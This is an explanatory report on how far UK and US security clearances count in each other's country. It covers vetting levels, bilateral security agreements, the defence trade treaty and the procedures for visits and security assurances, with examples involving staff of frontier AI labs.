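# Whether UK and US security clearances count in each other's country, and what this means for AI company staff

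## What is a security clearance, and what could it mean for another country to accept it?

A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The United Kingdom and the United States each make these decisions under their own rules, though they share many secrets. Suppose an American researcher at the US headquarters of an AI company holds a US Secret clearance because she does some of her work under a government contract. The company posts her to its London office for a year. Before she leaves, a colleague asks whether her clearance will still count there.

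If a particular piece of work calls for it, the US government can tell the British government that someone holds a US clearance, and the British government can rely on that statement. The clearance does not become a British one, and by itself it gives the holder no access to secret information in the UK. Whether this means the clearance "counts" there depends on what is meant by the word. The usual term is "reciprocity", which people use for at least four different arrangements, not all of which exist between the two countries.

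Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have new reasons to ask whether another country would accept their staff's clearances. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, along with a classified benchmarking process. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to prepare for the benchmarking. A presidential memorandum of the same month directs defence and intelligence bodies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum also directs agencies to guard those models against foreign adversaries.

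None of this makes a lab's own secrets classified. The most valuable of them are usually the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever copies them run the model. The US rulebook for companies that handle government secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), reserves the word "classified" for information that the government has determined to need protection, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, and has designated accordingly. Weights that a company trained for its own business are company property, however closely it guards them, and staff need no clearance to work on them unless the government steps in. (Some lab work does fall on the classified side, and a later section sorts out which.)

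### What has to come with a clearance

A clearance establishes that a person is eligible to see classified information, but it does not by itself give them access to any. Under the US manual, a company may give an employee classified information only if she holds a clearance at the right level, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need to know. Whoever already holds the information decides whether she needs it to perform a task on a classified contract or programme. Two colleagues with the same clearance may therefore have access to different information.

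People cannot apply for a clearance on their own behalf. They need a sponsor, which is the government body or cleared company whose work requires the vetting. In Britain, United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) does most of the vetting. It explains to applicants in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the sponsor is usually a human resources officer or a company security controller, who confirms that the role requires a clearance and opens the application. The sponsoring authority, rather than the individual, then owns the clearance, which makes it unlike a driving licence that its holder can take abroad and show to people.

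American rules are similar. A company may request only as many clearances as its contracts need, only for its own employees and consultants, and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". It can start the process before a new hire's first day, but only once the person has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance being granted. Britain doesn't allow speculative vetting either, and UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* repeats this in its section on international clearances. A lab in either country therefore can't have fifty people vetted in case a secret project turns up.

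The company itself also needs approval, called a facility clearance. A US company cannot apply for one on its own; a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories, so a London office cannot share the facility clearance of its American headquarters. Permission to store classified material is a separate decision, so a company can have a facility clearance without being allowed to keep classified material on its premises.

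The British facility clearance, also known as List X status, seems to tie approval more closely to the building. A recent British treaty with Hungary, the *Agreement concerning the Protection of Classified Information* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), defines a facility clearance partly by the security measures in place within "a specified Facility".

### The levels, and where they fail to line up

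The UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* divides government information into three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?* reports that there were six until 2014, including CONFIDENTIAL. Vetting levels are a separate scale, set out in the UK Government's *National security vetting*.

The lowest level of UK vetting is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. Every civil servant and government contractor goes through it. It is not a clearance, though people sometimes list it as one. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and the newer Level 1B add a questionnaire, a fuller criminal records check and a search of the records of MI5, the Security Service. The CTC has a slightly different purpose from the other levels. It is for people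 who work near public figures at risk of attack, enter certain sensitive sites alone, or handle information useful to terrorists.

The Security Check (SC) adds a credit history check and allows regular access to SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of the person's finances, interviews with referees and an interview with the applicant, which UKSV says takes about three hours. Both have enhanced versions for particular posts.

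American clearance levels correspond more directly to the classification of the information. Disclosing Confidential information could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, and disclosing Secret information could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage. Top Secret is the level above both. The three levels require only two tiers of background investigation, one for Confidential and Secret and the other for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that could expose sources, methods or analytical processes. Access to SCI requires the investigation used for Top Secret, then a separate approval from the authority that controls the material.

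| Material or place | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday government information | BPSS, for OFFICIAL | No clearance |
| Confidential | No such tier; SC for a partner country's Confidential material | Confidential clearance |
| Secret | SC | Secret clearance |
| Top Secret | DV; SC for occasional, supervised access | Top Secret clearance |
| Specially restricted intelligence | DV for TOP SECRET codeword material; enhanced SC for SECRET codeword material | Investigation to the Top Secret standard, plus SCI approval |
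| People and sites at risk from terrorism | CTC or Level 1B | No matching level on this ladder |

The most obvious mismatch is that the UK has no CONFIDENTIAL tier. The Cabinet Office says in *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) that Britain will generally protect a partner's Confidential material as it protects its own SECRET material. The guide also warns British organisations not to take this as a reason to require foreign visitors to hold a Secret clearance to read their own country's Confidential papers. The gap probably matters less for Americans than it seems, because the US investigates people to the same standard for Confidential and Secret clearances.

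The levels at the top of the table seem harder to match. An SC holder may occasionally see TOP SECRET material under supervision, whereas a US clearance covers only its own level and those below. DV is the British level for TOP SECRET codeword material, but it is not equivalent to "Top Secret with SCI", because the US always decides on SCI approval separately from a Top Secret clearance.

The UK and US also differ in how they recheck people who already hold clearances. In the UK, a sponsor must formally review an SC after ten years (seven if the holder works for a contractor without a facility clearance) and a DV after seven. The US also used to reinvestigate cleared people periodically. It has stopped doing so for contractor staff and relies on continuous automated checks instead, under guidance announced in May 2026 by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees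 cleared contractors. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, counts 7,716 periodic reinvestigations scheduled across agencies in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 100 in the same quarter a year later. An American contractor's last investigation may therefore look old to a British security officer, but its age means little because automated checks have continued since.

### Four things people call reciprocity

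In Washington, "reciprocity" normally means that agencies of one government accept each other's clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Reciprocity in Security Clearance Policy*, an older commentary, uses the word this way. It quotes a House committee that was frustrated that transfers took months for someone who would keep working in the same space, but for the CIA instead of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

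The current rule is *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 7. An agency that takes someone on must first search the government's databases for an existing investigation or clearance. If it finds a clearance at the same level or higher, it has five business days to decide whether to accept it. If the directive's conditions are also met, the agency may not demand a new questionnaire, reopen the old file or order new checks.

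An agency may still decline to accept another agency's clearance if the investigation is more than seven years old, if new and relevant information has come to light, if the clearance was temporary or limited, or if it was granted despite a recorded shortcoming. It may also require a polygraph, though it must accept an earlier one that is current and of the type it needs. If the person is only visiting or exchanging information, the host agency must accept an active clearance, however old the investigation is. Admitting a visitor whom another body has cleared is a much smaller commitment than sponsoring that person's clearance, and the same is true between countries.

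Directive 7 binds only the US executive branch. A British ministry is not an "agency" as the directive defines the term, so the directive does not require US agencies to accept a British clearance.

Even within the US, reciprocity has only partly worked. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) described the directive as an attempt to "finally resolve" a longstanding problem. Later the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry association, found that agencies were still turning people away because a routine reinvestigation was in progress, even when there was nothing bad on file. INSA thought the directive left too much to interpretation. In July 2026 the congressional watchdog GAO still listed the computer systems for reciprocity among its priority concerns. Jamison (2026) reports in *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* that GAO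 also found that more than 60 percent of the selected data ODNI used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 was not reliable enough. Anyone proposing reciprocity between the US and UK should probably start from this record.

Britain's domestic counterpart is called a transfer. When a cleared person changes employer, the new sponsor asks UKSV to transfer the clearance, according to the advice for existing holders in UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. UKSV then decides whether the clearance qualifies.

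A security assurance, by contrast, is one government's written statement to another that a named person or site holds a clearance at a stated level. Under the treaty with Hungary, which is typical, the authority that wants confirmation sends the person's name, date and place of birth, nationality and employer, the level required and the reason for asking. The other side replies with the level and expiry date, or says that the person holds no clearance. It must also give notice if it later withdraws or downgrades a clearance it has confirmed. Neither country issues the person a new clearance during this process. The UK and the US exchange such assurances through channels described in later sections, and the researcher in London would depend on them.

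Mutual recognition would go further. A British sponsor could treat an American's Secret clearance as an SC, without new vetting or a case-by-case request to Washington, roughly as one US agency is supposed to treat another's clearance. The UK and the US have no such arrangement. It would be a bigger step than the word "recognition" suggests, because Directive 7 relies on things that US agencies share but the two countries don't: common investigative standards, databases that the agencies can search, and a single official with the final say in disputes.

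People also say "reciprocity" when they only want to know whether they will keep their own clearance if they work abroad for a time. The home country's rules decide this, so it needs no agreement between governments. If the American researcher stays on the US company's payroll, the company may end her access while she does not need it. It may restore her access when she returns, without a new investigation, provided that she is still eligible, her last investigation is still current and nothing adverse has turned up. Moving to a British subsidiary's payroll is riskier because it could count as a break in employment. The subsidiary would also need a US facility clearance to keep her cleared, which it could not hold because it is outside the United States.

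Whether a Briton who moves to the US keeps her clearance largely depends on whether her British sponsor retains her. The Ministry of Defence expects its sponsors to make sure that a clearance stays valid throughout a foreign posting. But if she resigns from a cleared job in London to join a lab in California, her clearance lapses once her employer reports her as a leaver. Under UKSV's *Aftercare and existing clearances*, a new British sponsor can have it reinstated within twelve months, but not if she has lived overseas for more than six of those months.

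## What have the UK and US governments agreed about each other's secrets and cleared people?

The British and American governments have had written agreements about secrets since the 1940s. These mostly cover information. Each government agrees to guard what the other sends it, use it only for the agreed purpose and not pass it on. Guarding a document requires deciding who may read it, and each government uses its own clearances to decide this for its own people. In practice, each country therefore relies on the other's vetting, although no published agreement makes a British SC clearance equivalent to a US Secret clearance.

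### The military agreements of 1948 to 1950

The US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* include a short security agreement that the two countries' chiefs of staff approved in August 1948. Each side agreed to keep the other's classification markings, safeguard the information accordingly, use it in manufacturing only for military purposes, and disclose none of it to a third country without consent. In January 1950 negotiators in Washington added several more papers, and the set became known as the Burns-Templer Agreements, after the generals who led the two delegations. The opening paper committed both governments to "full and frank interchange to the greatest practicable degree", but let either exclude a new field by notifying the other.

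Under one of the papers, which is a single sentence long, putting nationals of third countries on work with classified military information was "a matter entirely within the discretion of the employing nation", which would be responsible for the safeguards. On its face, this let Britain employ a Norwegian on work with American secrets without asking the US government.

Both governments have tightened their rules since 1950, so a person's nationality seems to matter more now. Under the UK Government's 2020 guide to international exchanges, British organisations usually need a partner's written approval before they show its Confidential or Secret material to someone who isn't British. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids American contractors to disclose a foreign government's information to third-country nationals without that government's written consent.

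### The General Security Agreement of 1961

The main agreement between the two countries dates from 14 April 1961. It consists of general security procedures and an exchange of letters between Harold Caccia, the British ambassador, and Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State. In the letters, each government promised four things about information it received from the other:

- It would not release the information to a third government without approval.
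- It would give the information substantially the same protection as the sender did.
- It would use the information only for the purpose given.
- It would respect any private rights involved, such as patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

The text of the agreement was itself secret for decades. When an MP asked for a copy to be placed in the Commons library, the defence minister John Spellar replied on 8 March 2000 that the agreement was still classified. He said both governments would have to agree to declassify it and were discussing this (Hansard, 2000).

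The US State Department has since released the agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, after the campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued for records on intelligence sharing in July 2017. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the agreement's main provisions. The group searched government websites and academic databases and found references to the agreement, but no sign that either government had published it.

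The list of general security agreements in the British guide of March 2020 also omits the United States. But the UK government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), guidance from the same month, still requires departments to accredit their facilities under the agreement, so the omission doesn't mean that it had lapsed.

The 1961 text is only part of what is in force. Privacy International found parliamentary references to amendments in 1983 and 1984, and to a "Security Implementing Arrangement" that the two defence ministries made in 2003. The group also concluded that the 1961 agreement probably counts in US law as one the president made on his own authority, without Congress. If so, the two governments could probably amend or extend it without new US legislation.

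The Code of Federal Regulations describes bilateral security agreements in general. They require each government to give the other's classified information substantially the same degree of protection. They also limit how the recipient may use the information, restrict transfers to third parties and protect proprietary rights. The agreements partly meet a condition of US arms export law that requires a foreign government to agree to protect American classified equipment before receiving any.

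But these agreements do not commit either government to share anything or authorise anyone to release a particular document. Even an SC holder in London with a good reason to read an American report cannot see it until an American official decides that it can go to Britain. Similarly, under the UK Government's guide, a department may send classified material abroad only if there is a business requirement, the recipient needs to know, the originator consents, and the partner can and will protect it under agreed arrangements.

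The 1961 agreement covers only official information that one government has classified and passed to the other through government channels. It doesn't apply when an American AI lab copies unclassified model weights to its own London office, because none of these conditions is met.

It would require Britain to respect a lab's trade secrets when handling technical details that the lab had given to the US government and that the government had then classified and sent to London.

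### The industrial annex of 1984

The 1961 promises are between governments, but companies do much of the secret work. An Industrial Security Annex therefore covers contracts, subcontracts and negotiations that involve either country's classified information. Such material must normally pass between the countries through officials whom the governments have designated, so a company cannot send it directly to its partner abroad.

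Privacy International quotes an exception relevant to the London offices of American companies. The British government may give classified material directly to a firm in the UK that is under American ownership, control or influence, and the US government may do the same for a British-owned firm in the United States. The firm must hold a "reciprocal security clearance", and the sending government's disclosure policy must allow the release of that kind of material.

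A reciprocal clearance appears to be a facility clearance for a company whose parent is in the partner country, limited to information that the partner could receive anyway, though the quoted passages do not define the term. The agreements between the two countries use "reciprocal" here to describe the approval of a firm, not of its staff. An American lab's British subsidiary could presumably qualify if it had a classified British contract. A firm controlled by a third country cannot qualify unless the releasing government makes an exception.

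A later agreement between the two countries dates the annex to 18 April 1984. The quoted clauses are therefore safer evidence for the 1980s than for the 1960s, although the annex may have replaced an older one with similar wording. Privacy International treats the annex as evidence of how governments used private contractors in the early Cold War, which is doubtful given this date.

The later agreement also shows how the two governments can keep an agreement on a new subject short by relying on the security rules in the 1961 text. The UK government's *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005) sets out an agreement, signed in July 2002, on joint research into detecting chemical and biological weapons. Scientists from one country could work for agreed periods at the other's laboratories, including those of contractors. Everyone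 had to handle classified information under the 1961 agreement and the 1984 annex, both "as amended". The negotiators wrote no new clearance rules for the scientists and left further details to implementing arrangements.

### What similar agreements require of cleared people

The published extracts from the 1961 agreement and its annex contain little about individual clearances. Those rules are more likely to be in the 2003 arrangement between the two defence ministries. Two published texts suggest what that arrangement may contain, but they are only analogues, because each is an agreement between one of the two countries and a third party.

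The closer parallel to the British arrangement is the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* between the Dutch defence minister and the US Department of Defense. It has almost the same title and also implements a general security agreement, in this case an American-Dutch one of 1960. The Dutch government files it under 1990, but its wording must be later because it cites Dutch security rules of 2002, which also puts it close in date to the British arrangement.

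Under the Dutch text, a person may see information at Confidential level or above if she needs to know it and has been "security cleared by either of the Participants" to the right level. The word "either" allows one country's clearance to count for the other's information. The two governments confirm clearances to each other through written assurances, as Britain and Hungary do.

The assurance takes one of two forms, depending on who employs the person. If she works for a government body or contractor in the country that cleared her, that country certifies the level she holds. If she is going to work for the other government or one of its contractors, her country of citizenship states whether she is eligible for a clearance at the level requested. If the British arrangement follows the same pattern, the US could certify the existing clearance of an American researcher who stayed employed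 by a cleared US company. If she joined a British contractor, the US would give only an opinion on her eligibility, and Britain would decide whether to clear her.

Under the Dutch text, the recipient may not disclose the sender's classified information to any person "holding the citizenship of any third country" without the sender's written consent. Read literally, that includes an American who also has a French passport. The two ministries also agreed that the arrangement creates no rights or obligations under international law, so anyone turned away by either government could not rely on it in an international court.

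Britain and Estonia signed their agreement in 2021, and it was in force by 2024. It is a treaty rather than an arrangement between ministries. Each country vets people under its own laws and doesn't have to adopt the other's methods, but it must provide information about its security standards on request and report significant changes in its law. Either country may ask the other to review a clearance if it has a valid reason.

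The treaty's nationality rules are stricter at the top level. At SECRET, a cleared person needs no special approval if at least one of her nationalities is British or Estonian. At TOP SECRET, if she has any other nationality, the country that supplied the information must approve her access in writing. A cleared British-French engineer could therefore read Estonian SECRET papers without special approval but would need Estonia's written permission to read TOP SECRET ones.

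The two texts would treat that engineer differently at SECRET, so the UK-US rule may not match either of them. The UK Government's guide is closer to the Estonian version. It lets British dual nationals see a partner's information without the partner's approval, provided they have no conflict of loyalty.

### The diplomatic note of August 2011

The clearest public statement between the UK and the US about cleared people is a diplomatic note that the US State Department sent to the British Embassy in Washington on 11 August 2011. It deals with staff at British companies that receive American defence equipment or technical data. These companies often employ people with two nationalities or the nationality of a third country. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control who may have access to such items, but one provision lets a foreign company share unclassified items with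 these employees without separate American approval if it screens the employees adequately against the risk that the items will be diverted.

In the note, the State Department recognised the BPSS as meeting the screening requirement, so a British employer doesn't have to put every such employee through SC to satisfy this part of the American rules. The department understood the BPSS to cover nationality rules for government service where they apply, immigration status, criminal records, impostors seeking a job for commercial or personal gain, and other signs of a person's suitability.

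The State Department also recorded its understanding that the BPSS, though not a clearance, allows access to British secret assets. The British rules described earlier are stricter and require an SC for regular access.

A separate paragraph allows employees with "appropriate security clearances issued by the United Kingdom Government" to access American defence articles, including technical data, that are classified as well as export-controlled, in accordance with the 1961 agreement as amended. The US government thus accepts in writing that British vetting can be good enough for American secrets, without a second investigation by an American agency.

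However, the paragraph uses the word "may", which gives permission but not a right, so the US must still decide whether to release the material. It covers defence articles, which are the items on the US list of controlled munitions, but not every kind of classified information. The State Department also wrote nothing about whether an American clearance counts in Britain.

The two governments also expected to exchange information about companies' security programmes, and personal data about individuals, when investigating the diversion of defence articles. The arrangement would take effect when Britain replied, and the State Department said neither the note nor the reply was meant to be binding under international law. The arrangement is good evidence of what the two governments intended, but a company could not enforce it against either of them.

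### The approved community

The Defence Trade Cooperation Treaty, which the two governments signed in June 2007, lets many American defence articles move to Britain, and between approved sites there, without an ITAR licence. In exchange, the articles must stay within what the treaty calls the "Approved Community", the government bodies, companies and people that meet conditions agreed in advance.

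The US and UK governments' *Implementing Arrangement Concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* requires a British company to have List X status to join. The Ministry of Defence and the State Department then look at its ownership, any breaches of export control law, its American licensing history and its dealings with countries that either government has proscribed. Both departments must agree to admit it.

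Either government can also have a company removed from the community. It first gives the other government 24 hours to offer mitigating information. If it still wants the company removed, it can have the company suspended, and the two governments must consult within 30 days. If either is still not convinced that the company should stay, the company is removed.

American companies qualify more easily. They qualify if they are registered with the US government and eligible to export defence articles, and their employees need security accreditation only "as appropriate".

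In Britain, members of the armed forces may have access to the articles, as may others who hold at least an SC and need to know. This is closer to mutual recognition than anything else the two countries have published on defence trade. The US has accepted a British level of vetting as a standing condition, and the treaty's rules do not require a company to ask the US government about each SC holder. However, the US must approve anyone with the nationality of a country on its arms embargo list, and the two governments consult about people with close ties to a country of concern. The rules for the British side also require a British clearance and mention no American equivalent, so it is unclear from them how an American with only a US clearance could work in a British company's team.

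The BPSS, which the State Department accepted for ITAR screening in 2011, is not enough under the treaty. According to the UK government's guidance, even unclassified American articles get a "RESTRICTED" marking when they enter the community, to bring them under British security rules and the Official Secrets Act. A company that chooses the treaty over a licence avoids the licence paperwork, but more of its staff therefore need an SC.

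The treaty also covers only certain work: joint military and counter-terrorism operations, joint defence programmes, approved projects for the British government, and contracts for the US government. The governments keep a list of technologies that the treaty excludes altogether. Newer export exemptions under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the UK and the US, now apply to some of the same work.

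Like the other arrangements, the treaty builds on the 1961 agreement, and the preamble in the UK government's published text recognises that agreement's principles. The treaty is about exports. It lets an SC holder at an approved company work with an American component for an approved project, but it doesn't give them access to unrelated American secrets or entry to US government buildings.

### Nuclear secrets

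A separate agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, covers atomic weapons, the reduction of nuclear threats and naval nuclear propulsion. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the US has with any country. The two governments have amended it ten times.

The agreement's provisions on transferring materials and equipment used to expire unless they were renewed every ten years. A 2024 amendment removed the time limit, so the whole agreement now continues indefinitely. It also clarified which levels and types of information the two countries may exchange. A 2004 amendment revised the security annex to reflect practice at the time on personnel and physical security, according to a message from President Bush to Congress quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy.

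The agreement gives the government supplying information more explicit control over who sees it than the published parts of the 1961 agreement do. Under the consolidated text in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, that government can specify which categories of people may have access and how widely the recipient may distribute the information. It also applies its own internal procedures before it shares anything. Suppose the other government accepts a researcher with a Secret clearance for a defence project under the 1961 agreement. She would still have no access to nuclear weapons information unless the government that supplied it allowed people in her category to see it.

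## How does one government vouch for a cleared person to the other?

Officials vouch for cleared people on two standard forms. They use an information sheet to ask the other government whether a named person or site holds a clearance. They use a visit request to ask it to let a cleared person into a particular building on particular dates, and they certify the person's clearance on the same form. Someone who flies over for a few secret meetings a year may only deal with visit requests.

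In Britain, the Cabinet Office is the National Security Authority, which is ultimately responsible for classified information exchanged with other countries. The Ministry of Defence handles industrial security and runs a centre for defence contractors. In the United States, DCSA does most of this work for cleared contractors. A company's security officer deals only with the authorities in their own country, which deal with the other government.

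### Checking a person's clearance

Suppose a cleared American company employs a British engineer on a NATO contract, and she tells the company that she holds SC. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out what happens next:

1. The NATO body behind the contract writes a letter confirming that she needs a clearance.
2. The company's security officer sends DCSA the letter, proof of her citizenship and a Personnel Security Clearance Information Sheet.
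3. DCSA asks the British authorities about her clearance, and they reply to DCSA.
4. DCSA notifies the security officer.
5. The company submits a visit request for each site named in the letter.

Neither the engineer nor her employer can vouch for her at any point. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) is just as strict, requiring a foreign company that wants to verify a British clearance to ask its own national authority to send the information sheet. For contracts outside defence, the Cabinet Office rejects forms that the cleared person or a contractor has filled in.

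Requests also go the other way. According to the Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Industry Security Assurance Centre* (updated April 2026), the centre helps British companies verify foreign citizens' clearances through those citizens' national authorities. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018) commits the US to give other governments assurances about American citizens when they make a valid request.

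Assurances can also fill gaps in a country's own vetting, according to the same manual. American investigators may struggle to check the years a US citizen spent abroad, so the US may need an assurance from the country where she lived before it clears her. An American who spends several years in a London office could therefore need British help with her next US clearance.

The ban on speculative vetting applies here too. The British authorities refuse requests that are not tied to a classified contract, are for a higher clearance level than the work needs, or fall outside Britain's agreements with the country concerned. They can make an exception while companies are still bidding if the foreign government confirms in writing that bidders need to see classified information.

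If the person has no clearance yet, her own country may vet her for the other country's contract. Britain will consider doing this for a British national. According to the 2021 guidance, SC takes one month on average and DV takes three to six months.

The guidance covers fewer cases for employees of UK contractors who are not British. Britain will consider vetting such an employee for a NATO contract if he has lived in the UK for the past five years, but the guidance does not extend this to American contracts. If he needs a clearance from his own country for such work, the Cabinet Office forwards his application to the authorities there.

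### Checking a site

An American company that wants to give a classified subcontract to a British firm must also check the firm's premises. Its security officer sends DCSA a separate information sheet with the site's name and address, a security contact, the clearance level needed and the contract that requires it. DCSA then asks the British authorities for confirmation.

The UK Government doesn't issue certificates for facility clearances, so the British firm cannot speed this up by producing one. If the firm has no clearance, it can't ask for one itself, but the American authorities can use the information sheet to ask Britain to consider granting one. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024) also limits each clearance to a particular facility, so a company with several sites may need several clearances.

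A firm's British office doesn't need a facility clearance if its staff will read the secret material only at the American site and bring none of it back. In that case, the British government will not start the process of granting one. The staff still need personal clearances.

The American company must verify a foreign site's clearance again every year.

### When a visit request is needed, and for how long it lasts

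Under the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group's *Standard International Visit Procedures* (2007), governments generally have to certify a visitor's clearance only if the visit involves access to information or areas at Confidential level or above. A researcher who visits an ordinary office to discuss unclassified code therefore doesn't normally need a certificate. But according to the rules for American contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations, many governments ask for a visit request for any visit to a government site or cleared company, even if nobody will discuss anything classified.

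The UK and the US use similar names for the types of visit but set different limits. The American definitions below apply to US contractors' trips abroad.

| Type | American definition | British rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | A single short visit, normally 30 days or fewer | Valid for up to one year for trips abroad, or three years for foreigners coming to the UK |
| Recurring | Repeated visits, normally over a period of up to one year | Any number of visits within 12 months |
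| Long-term | A single extended stay, normally up to one year | Not a separate type |
| Emergency | A visit whose failure could seriously jeopardize a contract or lose the chance of one | Up to 30 days, with a letter explaining the urgency |

DCSA's *Instructions for United Kingdom (UK) Request for Visit (RFV) Form* caps an American's visit to Britain at 364 days, although British rules would allow a one-time visit to last three years. In the other direction, an American contractor can host a foreign national on an extended classified visit only if a contract or government agreement makes the visit essential.

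The UK Government's 2020 guide advises British contractors to submit visit requests 20 working days in advance. It still seems current, because the Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally*, a Cabinet Office web page updated in August 2025, doesn't mention a replacement.

For a trip to the US, the Ministry of Defence asks for at least 35 working days' notice rather than 20, because the request must be in the US Department of Defense's system 30 working days before the visit and the British side needs time to process it first. DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* give 21 working days for foreign visitors, but a British traveller should follow the ministry's longer and more recent deadline.

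Americans need to allow about six weeks for a request to visit Britain. DCSA's instructions for the form set aside five business days for its own processing and 35 calendar days for the British review. DCSA won't accept a request more than 90 days before the visit, so the company has a window of less than two months to file.

### A three-day Secret meeting

Suppose an engineer with SC clearance works for a cleared company in Bristol. An American contractor in Virginia invites her to a three-day meeting in early March about a radar that the two companies are developing for their governments. Some of the discussion will be at Secret level. The meeting requires four separate permissions.

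| Permission | Who gives it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The British vetting authorities, with an assurance from the British government to the US | Whether she is eligible to see SECRET information |
| Need to know | Authorized officials at the place she is visiting | Whether her work requires this particular information |
| Disclosure decision | A US official with authority over the information | Whether the US is willing to release it to Britain |
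| Export authorization | The US State or Commerce Department, through a licence or an exemption | Whether the company may give controlled information to a foreign person |

The US Department of Defense directive *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) treats a person's clearance, their need to know and the decision to release information to them as separate matters. It also limits foreign visitors to the level of information that US policy allows their governments to receive.

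An approved visit request can provide two of these permissions. It authorizes disclosure of the information listed in it and, for a government programme, may also exempt the host from needing an export licence.

An approved visit does not exempt a company from the licensing rules for a commercial deal. If the Virginia company wanted to sell a classified version of the radar to a British buyer, it would need permission to disclose classified information before making a proposal that would eventually involve such information. It would also need a separate export authorization.

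The engineer has to start by mid-January. She completes her part of the visit request and names a contact at the US Department of Defense. If she has no such contact, the American company needs an export licence or a similar approval, which she must quote on the form. Her company's security officer then confirms that her clearance is correctly stated and will stay valid throughout the visit.

The security officer sends the form to the Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office, which completes the official sections and passes it to the British Embassy in Washington. The embassy enters the request in the Department of Defense's Foreign Visits System, and the relevant American visit offices review it. The Control Office receives no further updates, so the engineer has to ask her host about the request's status.

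The US government can approve the request, deny it or decline to make a decision.

If the government approves the visit, the host receives a notice stating what classified and unclassified information it may disclose, and any limits. The host can still turn the visit down. If the host accepts, it must not tell the engineer how much she may see or what restrictions the government has imposed. If she asks about the radar and gets no answer, she may not learn whether her host doesn't know or isn't allowed to say.

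If the US denies the request, it tells the British government and the host why. The engineer may still visit, but the host can only discuss information already in the public domain.

If a visit does not support a US government programme, the US government treats it as "non-sponsored" and declines to decide on the request. This is not a refusal, and the meeting can still go ahead. The host company can disclose classified information if it has an export authorization covering that information and the US government has told it that Britain provided the required security assurance. It needs the export authorization because the visit request has not given it permission to disclose anything.

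Even if the US approves the engineer's visit, she can't bring a disc of SECRET slides with her unless both governments have approved the arrangements for carrying it by hand. If she brought one without authorization, the American company would have to report it to DCSA. She also can't normally take charge of the company's classified papers, which must stay under its control.

If the meeting moves to an earlier date, she can't amend the request to match. British rules don't let her add another site either, although American rules may let her use the approval at another division of the host's corporate family if the disclosures there are for the same purpose and stay within the original limits.

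An American attending a similar meeting in Bristol would apply through DCSA. Her employer's security officer submits the form, and DCSA certifies her clearance, but the British decide whether to allow the visit. The request must name a sponsor in the British government. If the relevant British authority agrees, the visits office sends the Bristol company an approval letter.

She also needs a final clearance. The US can give contractor staff interim access before their investigations are finished, but DCSA's *Outgoing International Visits* states that foreign governments do not recognize interim clearances. With only an interim clearance, she might be doing Secret work in Virginia but be unable to attend the Secret meeting in Bristol.

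### What an assurance leaves out

An assurance gives the result of vetting, but the evidence behind it generally seems to stay with the government that did the vetting. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Security Authority privacy notice* (2018) lists the personal data that the authority may handle when it confirms clearances and does related work. The list includes identity and contact details, such as passport number, nationality and home address, but not medical records, bank statements or notes from a vetting interview.

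Governments may share more sensitive information when one country helps the other carry out its own vetting, which is a separate process from confirming an existing clearance. If the US is investigating someone who used to live in Britain, it can ask the Cabinet Office for help, and the reply may include criminal or security information.

Governments rely heavily on people to report problems with someone who is already cleared. For staff on international contracts, the UK government treats a clearance as an assessment made at the time of vetting and relies on employers to report later concerns. The holder must also report an arrest or a significant change in her finances, among other things. If neither she nor her employer reports a problem, the UK government may have nothing to pass on to the US.

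If an American visitor loses her eligibility, leaves her company or comes off the contract, the company must submit an amendment removing her from the visit request. In each case the company writes "removal" where her clearance would normally appear, so a British host might not be able to tell whether she has resigned or lost her clearance.

Her own employer may not know the reason either. When the US suspends a contractor employee's clearance, it tells the employer but never explains why.

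The Ministry of Defence's guidance on amendments covers adding visitors and extending visits, but has no instructions for removing someone who has lost a clearance. The UK and the US may well have promised to tell each other about withdrawn clearances, as the UK and Hungary did, but the published rules don't show whether they have.

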